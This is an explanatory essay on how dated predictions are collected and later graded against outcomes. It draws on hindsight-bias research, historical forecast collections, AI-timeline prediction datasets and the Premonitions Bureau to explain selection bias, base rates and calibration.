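# Recording Dated Predictions and Comparing Them Later with What Happened

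## What a dated prediction is and why people record them

A dated prediction is a statement about the future whose wording, author and date are on record. People have made such statements for centuries, in sermons, newspapers, magazines and letters to their descendants, and some have preserved them so that somebody could later compare them with what happened. In December 1993, for example, the technologist Nicholas Negroponte told readers of *Wired* magazine that within five years more than one in ten people would wear head-mounted computer displays while travelling by bus, train or plane. *Predicting the Present* (Kelly, 2026) reprints the line with its author, issue and page. The prediction is easy to judge because it set a deadline, and by the end of 1998 almost nobody wore such a display.

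A text can have an author, a date and a setting in the future without being a prediction. In 1896 the *Chicago Times-Herald* offered $20 for the best description of an imaginary exposition in Chicago in the year 2000, with literary excellence as the first criterion. According to *Fair of the Future* (2024), the winning entry opened with Lake Michigan being stood on end, and third prize went to L. Frank Baum, who later wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. The entrants were trying to win a story contest rather than say what they believed would happen, so their entries contain little to check against later events.

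### Three forms of the practice

The oldest deliberate form is the time capsule, a sealed store of objects or messages meant to be opened on a set date. On 31 December 1900 the mayor of Detroit, William C. Maybury, closed a box of letters in which 56 prominent residents described their city and predicted its future. City officials opened it exactly a hundred years later. The seal stops authors from revising what they wrote, but it also means nobody else can learn from the contents until the capsule is opened. Many capsules are lost before their opening date because people forget where they are.

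People make other collections afterwards, by searching old texts when they already know how things turned out. Morris (2024), in *A 1924 newspaper predicted what life would be like today*, describes one such collector, Paul Fairie of the University of Calgary, who searched newspapers from 1924 for statements about 2024. The database at Elon University, whose entries give each prediction's words, author, date and place of publication, is a larger example. Collectors who work this way don't have to wait for the outcomes, but because they already know them, they can hardly avoid noticing the striking hits and the funny misses first.

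The third form is the open register, a public list where people record predictions and anyone can read them before the outcomes are known. Readers may notice if the compiler removes an embarrassing entry, and they can object to vague wording while the author can still fix it.

Many well-known examples fall between these forms. An editor asks a group of people a question, prints the answers at once and accepts no more, and a historian finds the list decades later.

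### Why memory cannot do the job

Recording predictions is necessary because people can't reliably recall what they used to expect. The classic evidence is *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), a technical report by Fischhoff and Beyth, two psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. A journal version followed in 1975. Fischhoff and Beyth based their research on President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow.

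Just before Nixon's trip to China, students at the researchers' own university estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, of each of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States setting up a permanent mission in Peking without granting diplomatic recognition. Students there and in a class at the University of the Negev in Beer Sheba did the same for fifteen possible outcomes of his Moscow trip. Nobody told the students that a memory test would follow. Some time after each trip, they received the same outcomes in a new order and were asked to repeat their original probabilities. If they had forgotten one, they were to give the number they would have given at the time. They then marked which events had, to their knowledge, happened. In all, 119 students completed both rounds.

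About two-thirds of the students misremembered their predictions mostly in the direction of what they now believed had happened. This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe that they had expected it. The effect was clearest for events that the students thought had happened. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving these events higher probabilities than they had. For events that they thought had not happened, 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close enough to half that it could be due to chance.

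The bias seems to have grown with time, though the evidence is weaker than usually reported. For events believed to have happened, 67% of students showed the bias after two weeks and 84% after a longer gap, which Fischhoff and Beyth put at three to six months (their own dates imply nearly eight months for one group). For events believed not to have happened, the share fell from 64% to 51%. A chapter that the CIA (1999) published for intelligence analysts states that the bias grows with time for both kinds of event, but the 1974 figures do not support that.

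Those percentages count people. They leave open how far a typical memory moved, and for this Fischhoff and Beyth fitted two straight lines to the median answers:

- events believed to have happened: remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability
- events believed not to have happened: remembered probability = 7 + 0.63 × original probability

On the first line, students remember a rating of 20% as about 61%. On the second, they remember a rating of 80% as about 57%. Some of the points behind the lines rest on five or fewer answers, so the exact values deserve little weight. But the answers drifted towards two quite different values, depending on whether the student thought the event had happened, whereas ordinary forgetting would pull them all towards the same one.

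Misremembering a prediction can flatter the person who made it, and it can also keep them from learning from the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen, and now remembers having said 50%. This person resolves to be better prepared for events they think have a 50% chance, and is surprised again the next time a 30% event happens. Fischhoff later wrote that people who underestimate past surprises put their own ideas to "inordinately weak tests". The essay *Hindsight bias* quotes this passage to support its advice to write predictions down in advance.

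*Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) credits the Nixon study and another by Fischhoff with launching research on hindsight bias. One possible weakness is that the subjects were students with nothing at stake. The CIA chapter's author ran a small version with intelligence analysts, asking several to recall numerical estimates they had made earlier. The results leaned the same way but were not clear-cut. The larger difficulty was finding analysts to ask, because CIA estimates seldom contained numbers and often nobody could say for certain whether the event had occurred. Experimenters also briefed one set of subjects on the bias and told them to compensate for it, but they could not.

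People who read a written prediction don't have to rely on memory, but hindsight can still affect their judgment. In another experiment that the CIA chapter describes, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those whose text ended with a British victory put it at 57.2%. In variations of the experiment, telling people to answer as if they did not know the outcome made little difference. Anyone who reads a hundred-year-old prediction also knows the outcome, so the successful predictions look obvious.

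### From 1893 to 1981

People have long made dated predictions. *Casting the National Horoscope*, a 1945 paper by the historian Schlesinger, collects American examples going back to colonial times, many of them from clergymen who had calculated when the Second Coming would occur. In the eighteenth century, Jonathan Edwards settled on about the year 2000, a date he would not live to see. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, chose a much nearer date, about 1843. When that year passed without the event, he moved the limit to 21 March 1844, and his aides then persuaded him to announce 22 October. Some followers closed their shops or neglected their crops. After the October date also failed, the leaders kept saying that the event was near but stopped naming a day, so they could no longer be proved wrong when a date passed.

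The first large secular set of predictions in this history dates from 1893. Before the World's Columbian Exposition opened in Chicago that May, a press agency that supplied newspapers with ready-to-print copy asked 74 politicians, business leaders, writers and clergymen what American life would be like in the 1990s. Newspapers ran the answers over eight or nine weeks. One of four journalists in the 25 March instalment in the *Newark Daily Advocate* of Ohio, which Gizmodo reproduces, expected Chicago to become the country's greatest city. The Montana historian Dave Walter republished the series as a book in 1992, when readers could begin to compare the predictions with life in that decade.

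American Heritage's *Predicting the Present*, a column on Walter's book, finds that the contributors did best on technical and economic matters. John Wanamaker, the Postmaster General, expected the telephone to come within everyone's reach. The President's secretary thought that the White House would soon need enlarging, and work on a new wing began ten years later. The contributors did far worse on society. Senator William Peffer of Kansas was one of the few to predict air travel, but in the same essay he predicted a five-hour working day and the abolition of war. None of the 74 contributors mentioned the private gasoline-powered car or anticipated that deaths of young children from illness would become rare.

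In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* printed *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (Watkins, 1900), a single page of predictions that people still share. John Elfreth Watkins Jr. was reporting other people's views. He says in his preface, which the blog *Predictions from 1900* transcribes, that he asked experts at the country's leading institutions for forecasts in their own fields. He did not attach their names to the items, so it is unclear who made each prediction. *The next (last) 100 Years* (Rose, 2007) counts 29 predictions. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) credits Watkins with correctly predicting wireless telephone calls across the world and news photographs that arrive from China within an hour. It lists among his misses the disappearance of the letters C, X and Q, the near-extermination of mosquitoes, and the delivery of hot meals to private houses by pneumatic tube.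 Its remark that every item was an improvement in American life is too generous, since the list that Rose quotes includes airships serving as "deadly war-vessels".

Time capsules existed before the name did. The publicist George Edward Pendray coined the term for a Westinghouse project. On 23 September 1938, the company lowered a metal tube fifty feet into the ground at the site of the coming New York World's Fair, with instructions to leave it there until 6939. The tube held everyday objects, a newsreel and more than ten million words on microfilm. Predictions were a minor part of the contents. The physicist Robert Millikan came nearest to making one, but he hedged. He said a golden age without war was possible if representative government won its struggle against despotism, and that otherwise history would repeat itself.

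After the war, professional forecasters began producing lists of expected inventions, such as the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A popular version, *The Book of Predictions* by David Wallechinsky, Amy Wallace and Irving Wallace, followed in 1981, with 452 pages of forecasts from scientists, politicians, science-fiction writers and others. Wallechinsky and the Wallaces also ran a prediction contest and offered a housekeeping robot, "if available", as one of the prizes.

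### Measuring accuracy and reading the mood of a period

One reason people consult such records is to find out how good the predictions were. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) advises readers alarmed by technology executives' forecasts about AI to ask who benefits from the forecast and what evidence supports it. She also calls the human record of predicting disruptive events "abysmal". She may be right, but testing her claim about how often predictions came true requires a collection in which someone has graded each prediction, for example as a hit, partial or miss.

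The other purpose is historical, since old predictions are good evidence of what people hoped and feared. Schlesinger used his examples this way, as a guide to the American character, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether Miller's arithmetic was right. Novak (2026), in *Kids of 2026 Make Futuristic Predictions*, compares what American children of the mid-1970s said about 2000 with what a handful of ten-year-olds recently told the *New York Times* about 2050. The earlier group expected robot servants and undersea homes, and worried about a third world war and about people losing their jobs. Novak finds the new answers remarkably similar. The sample is small, but the similarity is at least a reason not to treat today's fear of unemployment as a response to today's machines alone.

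Kelly, who helped to found *Wired*, states the historical reading most strongly. After looking over quotations from the magazine's first five years, he concluded that "all predictions of the future are really just predictions of the present". The remark appeared in Edge's *Predicting the Present, First Five Years of Wired* (2010), and he repeated it sixteen years later. A writer at Econlib reached much the same view by looking at how moods changed between decades, from the space travel and flying cars of the 1960s to the worries about overpopulation in the 1970s.

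Taken literally, this goes too far. Negroponte was wrong about 1998, whatever his sentence reveals about 1993, and Wanamaker was right about the telephone. Kelly also observes that the quotations that hold up best came from people who saw their own time accurately, which seems more useful. Watkins, by contrast, misjudged his own time. He predicted that Americans would live fifty years "instead of thirty-five as at present", but life expectancy in 1900 was already 47.8, so his forecast had almost come true when he published it. By 2000, life expectancy was 77.

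Different predictions are useful for the two purposes. Watkins also thought that people would come to regard anyone unable to walk ten miles at a stretch as a weakling. When measuring accuracy, this is another miss, and one that is hard to define, but it may be the most useful line on the page for a historian of American attitudes to the body in 1900.

### Selection bias, base rates and calibration

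Anyone measuring the accuracy of a collection of predictions has to consider selection bias, the error that arises when the predictions collected are not typical of those people made. Schlesinger's essay gives two predictions about American independence that show the problem. In 1748 a Swedish traveller, Peter Kalm, heard Americans say that they would form a free state within thirty or fifty years. In 1760 Benjamin Franklin called it "impossible" that the colonies would unite against Britain. A collector who kept only Kalm's report would overstate the colonists' foresight, and keeping only Franklin's prediction would understate it. A large enough collection will also include some predictions that were right by chance. Westfahl attributes science fiction's famous successes to the law of averages, since a few of its thousands of predictions were bound to be right.

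Bias can also enter earlier, through the choice of whom to ask. All but six of the people who answered in 1893 were white men, and the series is strikingly cheerful. The American Heritage columnist doubts that the two facts are connected, because at least four of the women who answered were just as hopeful. But the answers of four prominent women don't show what immigrants or black working women would have said.

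A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who predicts "dry" every morning will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about weather. Watkins likewise deserves little credit for predicting that there would be more Americans in 2000 than in 1900, because every census after the first, in 1790, had shown growth. His figure of 350 to 500 million was the informative part of the prediction, but it was too high. The actual number was about 280 million.

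Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It can only be judged over many predictions. The students in the Nixon study were fairly well calibrated overall, but too sure about what would not happen. By their own later account, 10% of the events they had given no chance occurred, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. The probabilities the students later remembered giving showed far fewer such surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth would have missed most of the overconfidence if they had kept only the remembered probabilities.

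## Gathering predictions that were already published

A collector of old predictions can't choose whom to ask or how to word the question, because editors, reporters and the predictors themselves settled that long ago. The collector still decides where to look and what to keep, and those decisions can fix the result before anyone has graded a single entry. It is therefore best to write the rules down before starting to read. The procedure runs as follows:

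1. Set the subject and the period, with exact first and last dates.
2. List the publications and people to search, and record where that list came from.
3. Write the rule for inclusion, which defines a prediction and states which ones to leave out.
4. Copy the exact words, with the speaker, the date and the source.
5. Classify the entries by topic and by type of speaker.
6. Publish the rejected entries as well, with a reason for each.

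### How Elon University built its database

The Early 1990s Predictions Database shows most of these steps on a large scale. According to Elon University, it contains more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people on the future of networked communication. Janna Anderson, a professor at the university, compiled it in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates and funding from Elon and Pew Research.

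The compilers accepted only clearly dated statements, spoken or published between 1 January 1990 and 31 December 1995. They chose 1990 because Tim Berners-Lee developed the idea of the World Wide Web that year, and 1995 because the US government gave up its ownership of the network's backbone that year. This period is sensible for studying first impressions of the internet, but it would be a poor one for measuring how well people predict technology in general, because the compilers knew in 2003 that the internet had succeeded. Someone who gathered predictions about virtual reality from the same years would probably find more failed predictions like Negroponte's about head-mounted displays.

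The team first spent a month picking out 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s from research papers, books, periodicals and websites. According to Elon University's account of the method, they then spent eight months searching for those names in books, in newspaper and periodical databases, and through three search engines. They also included predictions from the right years that they came across by other people, which increased the number of names from 200 to a thousand. The predictions came from nearly 500 publications, and the team searched more than 40 books.

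After studying several hundred examples, the students also drew up and kept a list of words that tend to appear near a prediction. "Will" was the most common, and Elon University also lists "poised", "only a matter of time" and "my fear". The list makes the search easier to repeat, since another team can look for the same words in the same newspapers. But it also includes "if", "can", "next" and "change", which appear on almost any page, so the students still had to judge what counted as a prediction.

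The details the compilers recorded about each statement are the part most worth copying. According to Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database*, an entry names both the person who made the prediction and the author of the article or book that printed it. Most of the statements reached print through a reporter or editor, who may have shortened or misunderstood them, so a reader needs to know whose words they are. The entry also has separate fields for the date of the prediction and the date of publication, and it gives the medium, the title, and any page number or web address. The compilers expected some web links to stop working, so they kept paper copies of the originals. Each copy has a code with the cataloguer's initials and a number, so anyone who doubts an entry can trace it to the student who filed it.

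The team sorted the statements into eight topics, such as "Economic Structures" and "Information Infrastructure", and divided seven of those into subtopics. They took their first categories from earlier studies and changed them after logging the predictions. They put each prediction in only one category, even when it fitted several. This keeps the database tidy, but a count of the predictions on a subject can miss some of them. For example, a statement about encryption protecting people's privacy could be under "Communication" or "Controversial Issues", and a search of one would miss it if it were in the other.

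They also sorted the speakers into eight groups by background. One coder assigned each label and only one other person checked it. The compilers call these labels subjective and note that Negroponte, whom they put under "Pioneer/Originator", fitted several. Anyone comparing, say, scientists with journalists would do better to have two people label every speaker independently and to report how often they agreed.

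The compilers acknowledge other limits. Bill Gates and Negroponte have slightly too many entries because both wrote whole books of predictions. The compilers call the database "only a sample", though elsewhere on the same page they say they feel it is representative. The method can't really support that claim, because the 200 names belonged to people whom later writers still remembered as internet figures. A sceptic who dismissed the network in 1993 and moved on to other work was less likely to be among them. Search engines in 2003 could also find only what somebody had put online.

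Anderson's team graded none of the statements, saying it was too soon to judge most of them. The database therefore has no hit rate, and its themed pages of highlights can't supply a reliable one, because the compilers chose those quotations for being "brief, biting" or "edgy-incisive". A smaller collection, also at Elon University, *Forward 150 / Back 150*, groups forecasts from 2000 to 2006 by the year they were supposed to come true and invites readers to judge them. Human cloning and autopilot vehicles appear under 2015, and a space elevator under 2026–2045. Due dates are useful in any collection because a later grader can find every forecast that has fallen due, including forgotten ones.

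### How the inclusion rule changes the result

A dataset of predictions about human-level AI shows most clearly what an inclusion rule does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, had two researchers search the literature systematically for predictions about AI. They found 257, made from the 1950s onwards. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed these in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* and counted only 95 as predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

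The research group AI Impacts later revised those 95 predictions and ended up with 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed duplicates, summary results of surveys, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some data that someone had apparently gathered in a biased way. When one person had made several predictions less than ten years apart, it kept only some of them. It also added some predictions that the first search had missed. The average predicted date moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030, because a few very distant dates affect the average much more than the median. AI Impacts kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most of them with an explanation, so readers who disagree with a decision can reverse it and recalculate.

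A collector has to decide how to count repeated predictions, because counting every statement lets the people who talk most dominate the total. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 predictions in the version with one per person. When Keenable counts each statement separately, the total is 44 from 30 people, including six from Elon Musk. Neither count is wrong, but the first comes closer to describing forecasters, while the second describes what the public heard.

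A less visible error is to record people who say that something will happen by a certain date and ignore those who say it won't. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Kapor bet that none would. The original MIRI dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a worse case. A group of people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, and the dataset recorded only the "within 70 years" answers. A collector who does this will find a prediction of 70 years almost regardless of what the group believed, because the number came from the question.

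A collection of published predictions includes only what people chose to publish. AI Impacts suggests several reasons why early dates for AI are published more often: people tend to state views that they think others don't hold, a danger ten years away seems more urgent than one a century away, and optimists are more likely to enter the field. To estimate the effect, its researchers compared public statements with surveys of similar people. In one comparison the survey's median date was 23 years later than that of the statements, and in another it was two years earlier. Overall, they estimated that the statements were earlier by roughly a decade or somewhat less. The groups were small and hard to match, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a collection of quotations will make experts seem to expect AI sooner than they do.

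Collectors have less influence over which predictions are included if they use a whole list that someone else drew up. In December 2024 the *National Law Review* published 65 expert predictions about AI and law for the coming year. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes how its team split them into 141 separate claims and checked each one by hand. Because the team included everything on the list, it could not favour predictions that were amusingly wrong. But it also had to keep the original wording, and many of the claims were so vague that they could hardly turn out wrong.

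In *futurist predictions*, Luu tried the same approach with people, using Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them had poor records. To compare them with accurate predictors, he added several people from memory whom he already believed to have a decent record, and he warns that this may bias the result. Because he chose the second group for being good, the gap between the two groups can't show how much better the second group is than predictors in general.

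### AI collections of 2025 and 2026

Several people have recently built public collections of AI predictions, and the share that came true differs greatly between them. Much of the difference comes from which predictions each collection includes.

Patrick Grady's Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions covers seventy years of dated forecasts, including famous early ones by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Grady describes it as holding forecasts that "the calendar has already refuted" and forecasts that are still open (reprinted in The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*). It therefore has no place for forecasts that came true. Grady closes an entry when he judges it wrong, so the hit rate among closed entries is zero and would be zero even if AI forecasters as a group were excellent.

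*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records both hits and misses. Despite its title, its stated rule is to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". In mid-August 2026 it contained twelve predictions, of which five were settled. One was a hit, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and four were misses. The Ledger reports this as 20%. Even if those five were a random sample of all AI predictions, a 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to about 72%. The sample is far from random, because forecasts often get attention by being extreme.

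By early September, AI Forecast Ledger had dropped one of its twelve forecasts, a pending one about AI agents earning revenue. There may have been a good reason, but in a set this small, removing one forecast can noticeably change the eventual hit rate. A collector should therefore leave a withdrawn entry visible and state the reason next to it.

The Ledger's best feature is that it keeps the original quotation and an archived copy of the source beside its own summary and grading rule. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger grades this prediction by whether AI had displaced radiologists, measured by the number of radiologists and the demand for them. Doing better than radiologists is different from displacing them, and readers can see that the rule differs from the prediction only because the Ledger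 includes Hinton's exact words.

AI Prophecy Index (2025) selects predictions by person. It tracks 56 predictions by three people: 22 each from the researcher Carl Shulman and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 12 from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Most of the predictions that have a verdict are marked as confirmed, in assessments written with the help of AI. Following a few people closely is a good way to avoid picking only their most quotable lines, but the Index defines "prediction" loosely. One entry is the claim that no major AI lab has made quantitative commitments about how much of its labour or computing power it will redirect to alignment work at a critical time. This described the present, and the Index scored it as correct because it was still true. Counting such statements raises the hit rate without any foresight being needed. Another entry is the claim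 that deploying current models as agents is riskier than training larger ones, a judgment about risk with no date on which anyone could check it.

The fourth collection is "2025 in AI predictions", a yearly post on the forum LessWrong by jessicata. She calls it a convenience sample, meaning predictions she happened to come across, and prefers specific, near-term predictions because she can evaluate them sooner. Of eleven predictions about 2025, she judged one correct, one partly correct, and nine false or probably false. Most of the misses overestimated AI, but one, her own, underestimated it. She points out that people who make striking short-range predictions are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive, so the sample leans towards overestimates.

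Her readers improved the list. One asked why she had attached the year 2035 to a forecast by the research group Forethought. The forecast was for a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrived, whenever that might be. She agreed that she had misread it and replaced the entry. Another reader disputed her verdict on a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about how much code AI would write. A third asked whether a program could gather every empirical prediction made by the hundred or so most prominent AI commentators. Including every prediction would be a better rule than hers, if someone fixed the list of commentators first and checked that the program had not missed the dull predictions.

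These collections overlap, so their agreement is not independent evidence. For example, Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 appears in Grady's archive, the Ledger and the LessWrong post, so a reader who consults all three will see the same failed prediction three times.

### A worked example of selection bias

Suppose people made 100 predictions and 40 came true. Decades later, writers still quote 30 of the 60 misses because they are funny, but only 5 of the 40 hits because correct predictions of ordinary things are dull. A collector who searches those later writings finds 35 predictions, of which 5 came true, so the hit rate seems to be 14% when it was actually 40%.

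The same arithmetic works for any collection if it starts from the odds, meaning hits divided by misses:

odds in the collection = true odds × (share of hits that survive ÷ share of misses that survive)

Here the true odds are 40 hits to 60 misses. One in eight hits survives, compared with one in two misses, so a hit is a quarter as likely to survive as a miss. The odds among the surviving predictions are therefore 10 to 60, or one hit in seven.

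Collecting more predictions doesn't remove the bias. If people had made 10,000 predictions and later writers quoted hits and misses at the same rates as before, the collector would find 3,500 predictions, and 500 of them, still 14%, would be hits. Losing predictions doesn't distort the hit rate if hits and misses are lost equally often. If writers quoted half of the 40 hits and half of the 60 misses, the collector would find 20 hits among 50 predictions and get the right rate, 40%. Selective quoting can also make the hit rate look too high. A publicist who quoted 30 of the same predictors' hits and 6 of their misses could advertise a hit rate of 83%.

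To correct the figure, the collector needs to know how often hits and misses each survive, which can't be worked out from the 35 surviving predictions alone. The collector could estimate this by choosing some complete volumes of old magazines at random, grading every prediction in them, and checking which ones the collection already contains. If it contains one in eight of the hits and half of the misses, then its 5 hits represent 40 and its 30 misses represent 60. This takes a lot of work, and it may be easier to collect predictions from complete volumes from the start.

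An archive of failed predictions also makes people seem to have looked less far ahead than they did. Armstrong and Sotala had found that failed AI predictions covered similar time spans to the whole set, and they inferred that recent predictions were likely to be similarly flawed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions are disproportionately short-range, because the long-range ones have not yet had time to fail. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and it had not arrived by the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Ten-year predictions would then make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions.

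### Uses of a one-sided archive

Grady writes that the purpose of his archive is "neither ridicule nor vindication", and he does not offer it as a measure of accuracy. He writes that public forecasts affect research funding, policy and what the public expects, so people should see present predictions against that background. A one-sided archive can serve this purpose, because a handful of examples is enough to show that distinguished people have given firm dates for AI and been wrong, and that a speaker's eminence and confidence are not enough reason to accept a date. The examples do not show that the next forecast will fail, or that most past forecasts have.

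Such an archive is less useful for finding out why predictions go wrong. If every failed forecast in it extended a trend, a reader might blame that method, but successful forecasts that nobody collected may have used it too. For this reason, Luu relied on his memory for examples of successful predictors. It is equally hard to tell from such an archive whether forecasters generally expect things too soon. Keenable reports that all but one of its 23 forecasters did, but almost any list of deadlines that passed without the predicted event would show the same pattern.

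Collections can also help people decide what to ask next, and for this use it doesn't matter much whether they are complete or graded. Lee Rainie, the director of the Pew Internet Project, conceived the study that produced the Elon database, and that study led to a survey of technology experts (Elon University, 2004). Elon University says the old statements partly inspired the survey's questions. For one question, the experts considered whether the internet would, by 2014, greatly enlarge people's social networks and so increase trust in society.

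## Asking people for new predictions

Someone who asks for new predictions, unlike a collector of old ones, can choose whom to ask, ask everyone the same question and keep the dull answers along with the striking ones. But the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and the wording of the request may suggest ideas to them. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A historian who wants to know what people were thinking about can invite everyone to write whatever they like, while measuring accuracy requires fixed questions and a record of who answered.

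### Open calls to the public

The easiest method is to let anyone send in a prediction. Elon University did this from 2004 to 2013 with an online form, which attracted people who liked its database of predictions from the early 1990s. The university's *Voices of the People* has statements by nearly a thousand contributors, searchable by expertise, location and date.

Because contributors wrote in their own words, some raised ideas that few questionnaires would have listed, such as a web page made only of pop-ups. But many statements are too vague to grade. Only two of the twenty entries whose opening lines appear first mention a time. One contributor expected analogue communication to be dead within 20 years, and another expected a virus to knock out the networks in 2015 and leave only small bands of survivors. A third wrote that the net would draw people closer economically, but didn't say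 how to check this.

A larger response doesn't solve this problem. In the autumn of 2006 Yahoo ran an online time capsule, devised by the artist Jonathan Harris, and in thirty days people sent it 170,857 contributions of text, pictures, sound and video. Yahoo wanted a record of life in 2006, so the capsule is a poor place to look for predictions despite its size. People in their twenties sent 32,910, more than any other age group, but this only describes the people who chose to take part. Yahoo also let contributors vote on how to divide $100,000 among seven charities, which gave people a reason to contribute but not to think hard about what they sent.

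Asking more people makes the result more precise if the organiser picks them at random. The margin of error on a percentage is then at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of people, which is about ten percentage points for a sample of 100 and three for a sample of 1,000. The formula doesn't work for volunteers, because nobody knows how they differ from everyone else.

### How the request shapes the answers

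In 1976, the American bicentennial year, the oil company Atlantic Richfield used newspapers, magazines and television to ask the public about the country's future. About 60,000 people replied. According to Mental Floss' *11 Areas of Future Life Covered in The Tricentennial Report*, the company published its analysis the next year, with excerpts from the letters, in a book of just over seventy pages. The book had room for only a small share of the letters, so the excerpts can't show how common a view was.

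The company's advertisement, reproduced in full in Gizmodo's *Tricentennial Report Ad (Oakland Tribune, 1976)*, asked people to describe the changes they "would like to see", which invited wishes rather than forecasts. It also suggested answers, such as living underground or in plastic bubbles, choosing a spouse by computer, or replacing teachers with machines. The company promised to turn many of the ideas into commercials, which gave people a reason to send something striking.

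Energy drew more replies than any other subject. It was one of the first topics the advertisement suggested, but Americans had also lived through an oil embargo three years earlier and may well have raised it without the suggestion. An organiser can separate the two explanations by giving example topics to a random half of the respondents and comparing the two halves' answers.

Many of the letters are proposals. Gizmodo's *Grumpy Americans of the 1970s Wanted to Rewrite the Constitution* (2015) reprints one from an Alabama man who wanted a new constitution and one from an Oregon man who wanted a fourth branch of government to control the FBI and the CIA. These proposals are good evidence of distrust after Watergate, but they contain no predictions to grade. In other letters, a writer from Houston predicted reliable travel to the stars within a hundred years, and a high-school student predicted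 that Americans would eat barbecued chicken in pill form at their Fourth of July picnics in 2076.

### Children's predictions, fifty years apart

Novak compared predictions about 2050 that the *New York Times* had collected from ten-year-olds with predictions by children of the 1970s, which he had gathered over the years from newspapers and the Tricentennial Report. In 1976 Mary Bohen of Ohio expected a robot teacher, a robot maid and robots in every job. In 2026 Amani Green of Denver also expected robot butlers, but only for "higher-class citizens", and worried that people would lose everyday skills. Children in both periods mentioned robots, war, undersea homes and artificial body parts.

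In 1977, a boy in Ohio predicted that more young people would be unemployed by 2000. American fifth graders later predicted in The Hechinger Report's *How fifth graders see the world in 20 years* that robots would take over many jobs, and Green now expects companies to use AI instead of human workers.

These examples show that none of the ideas is new. They are much weaker evidence that children's expectations as a whole have stayed the same, because Novak could pick the ones that matched from many old predictions. He pairs the Texas child's undersea home with a modern one, but offers no modern counterpart for the same child's idea that people in 2000 might ride horses to the grocery shop.

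The Tricentennial Report differs from the *Times* article in other ways too. Its contributors were of all ages, they were looking a century ahead instead of 24 years, and they had read an advertisement full of suggestions. The children's drawings are a narrow sample. Most of those in Smithsonian Magazine's *1970s Children Draw Robot Presidents and Nuclear Apocalypse* come from one teacher's classes at a New York high school, so a theme that several pupils share may have come from a single lesson. One pupil, Tina Kambitsis, drew both a mushroom cloud destroying the world and a new Garden of Eden, which makes her hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist.

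For a sound comparison, researchers would ask the same question in both years, to children of the same age who were picked in the same way. Someone who didn't know which year each answer came from would then sort the answers by theme.

### The Premonitions Bureau

Collecting predictions in advance can still go wrong if the organisers have no rule for matching them to events, as a British newspaper's collection of premonitions shows. On 21 October 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The psychiatrist John Barker appealed through the London *Evening Standard* for people who had foreseen the disaster, and 76 replied. Moran (2022) explains that the weakness of these accounts was that Barker had collected them after the event. So from January 1967 Barker and the paper's science editor, Peter Fairley, asked readers to send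 in their premonitions before the events happened.

The New Republic counts 469 warnings in 1967 and more than 3,000 over the life of the Bureau, which Fairley's assistant Jennifer Preston kept going through the 1970s. Columbia Magazine's *Can Psychic Visions Save Us?* gives a figure of 723, which presumably covers 1967 and part of 1968. Eighteen of these (about 2.5%) came true "to some extent". The piano teacher Kathleen Middleton and the switchboard operator Alan Hencher supplied 12 of the 18.

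Whether 18 matches is a lot depends on how many luck alone would produce. If a typical premonition had a one in forty chance of resembling some event by accident, 723 of them would produce about 18 matches. According to Wiseman in *A data bank for the nation's dreams and visions*, Barker's team scored the reports for unusualness, accuracy and timing. But those scores don't measure how often equally close matches happen by chance.

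The Bureau's first big success shows the difficulty. On 21 March 1967 Hencher phoned Barker to warn of a plane crash. He described a Caravelle, a French jet, getting into trouble over mountains soon after take-off, with 123 or 124 people on board and one survivor. On 20 April a Britannia, a propeller aircraft, hit a hill near Nicosia in Cyprus while trying to land after almost ten hours in the air. Of the 130 people on board, 126 died. The *Evening Standard* printed Hencher's premonition the next day.

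In *The Premonitions Bureau* (Popular Science Books, 2022), a review of the journalist Sam Knight's book on the Bureau, Brian Clegg objects that Hencher got the type of aircraft and the stage of the flight wrong. Clegg also counts at least 14 airliner crashes in 1967 that killed significant numbers of people. If 14 such crashes fall at random through a year, the chance of at least one is about 68% in any 30 days and 90% in any 60. Knight puts the Nicosia crash nine days after the call, which would lower the chance to 29%, but the dates are 30 days apart.

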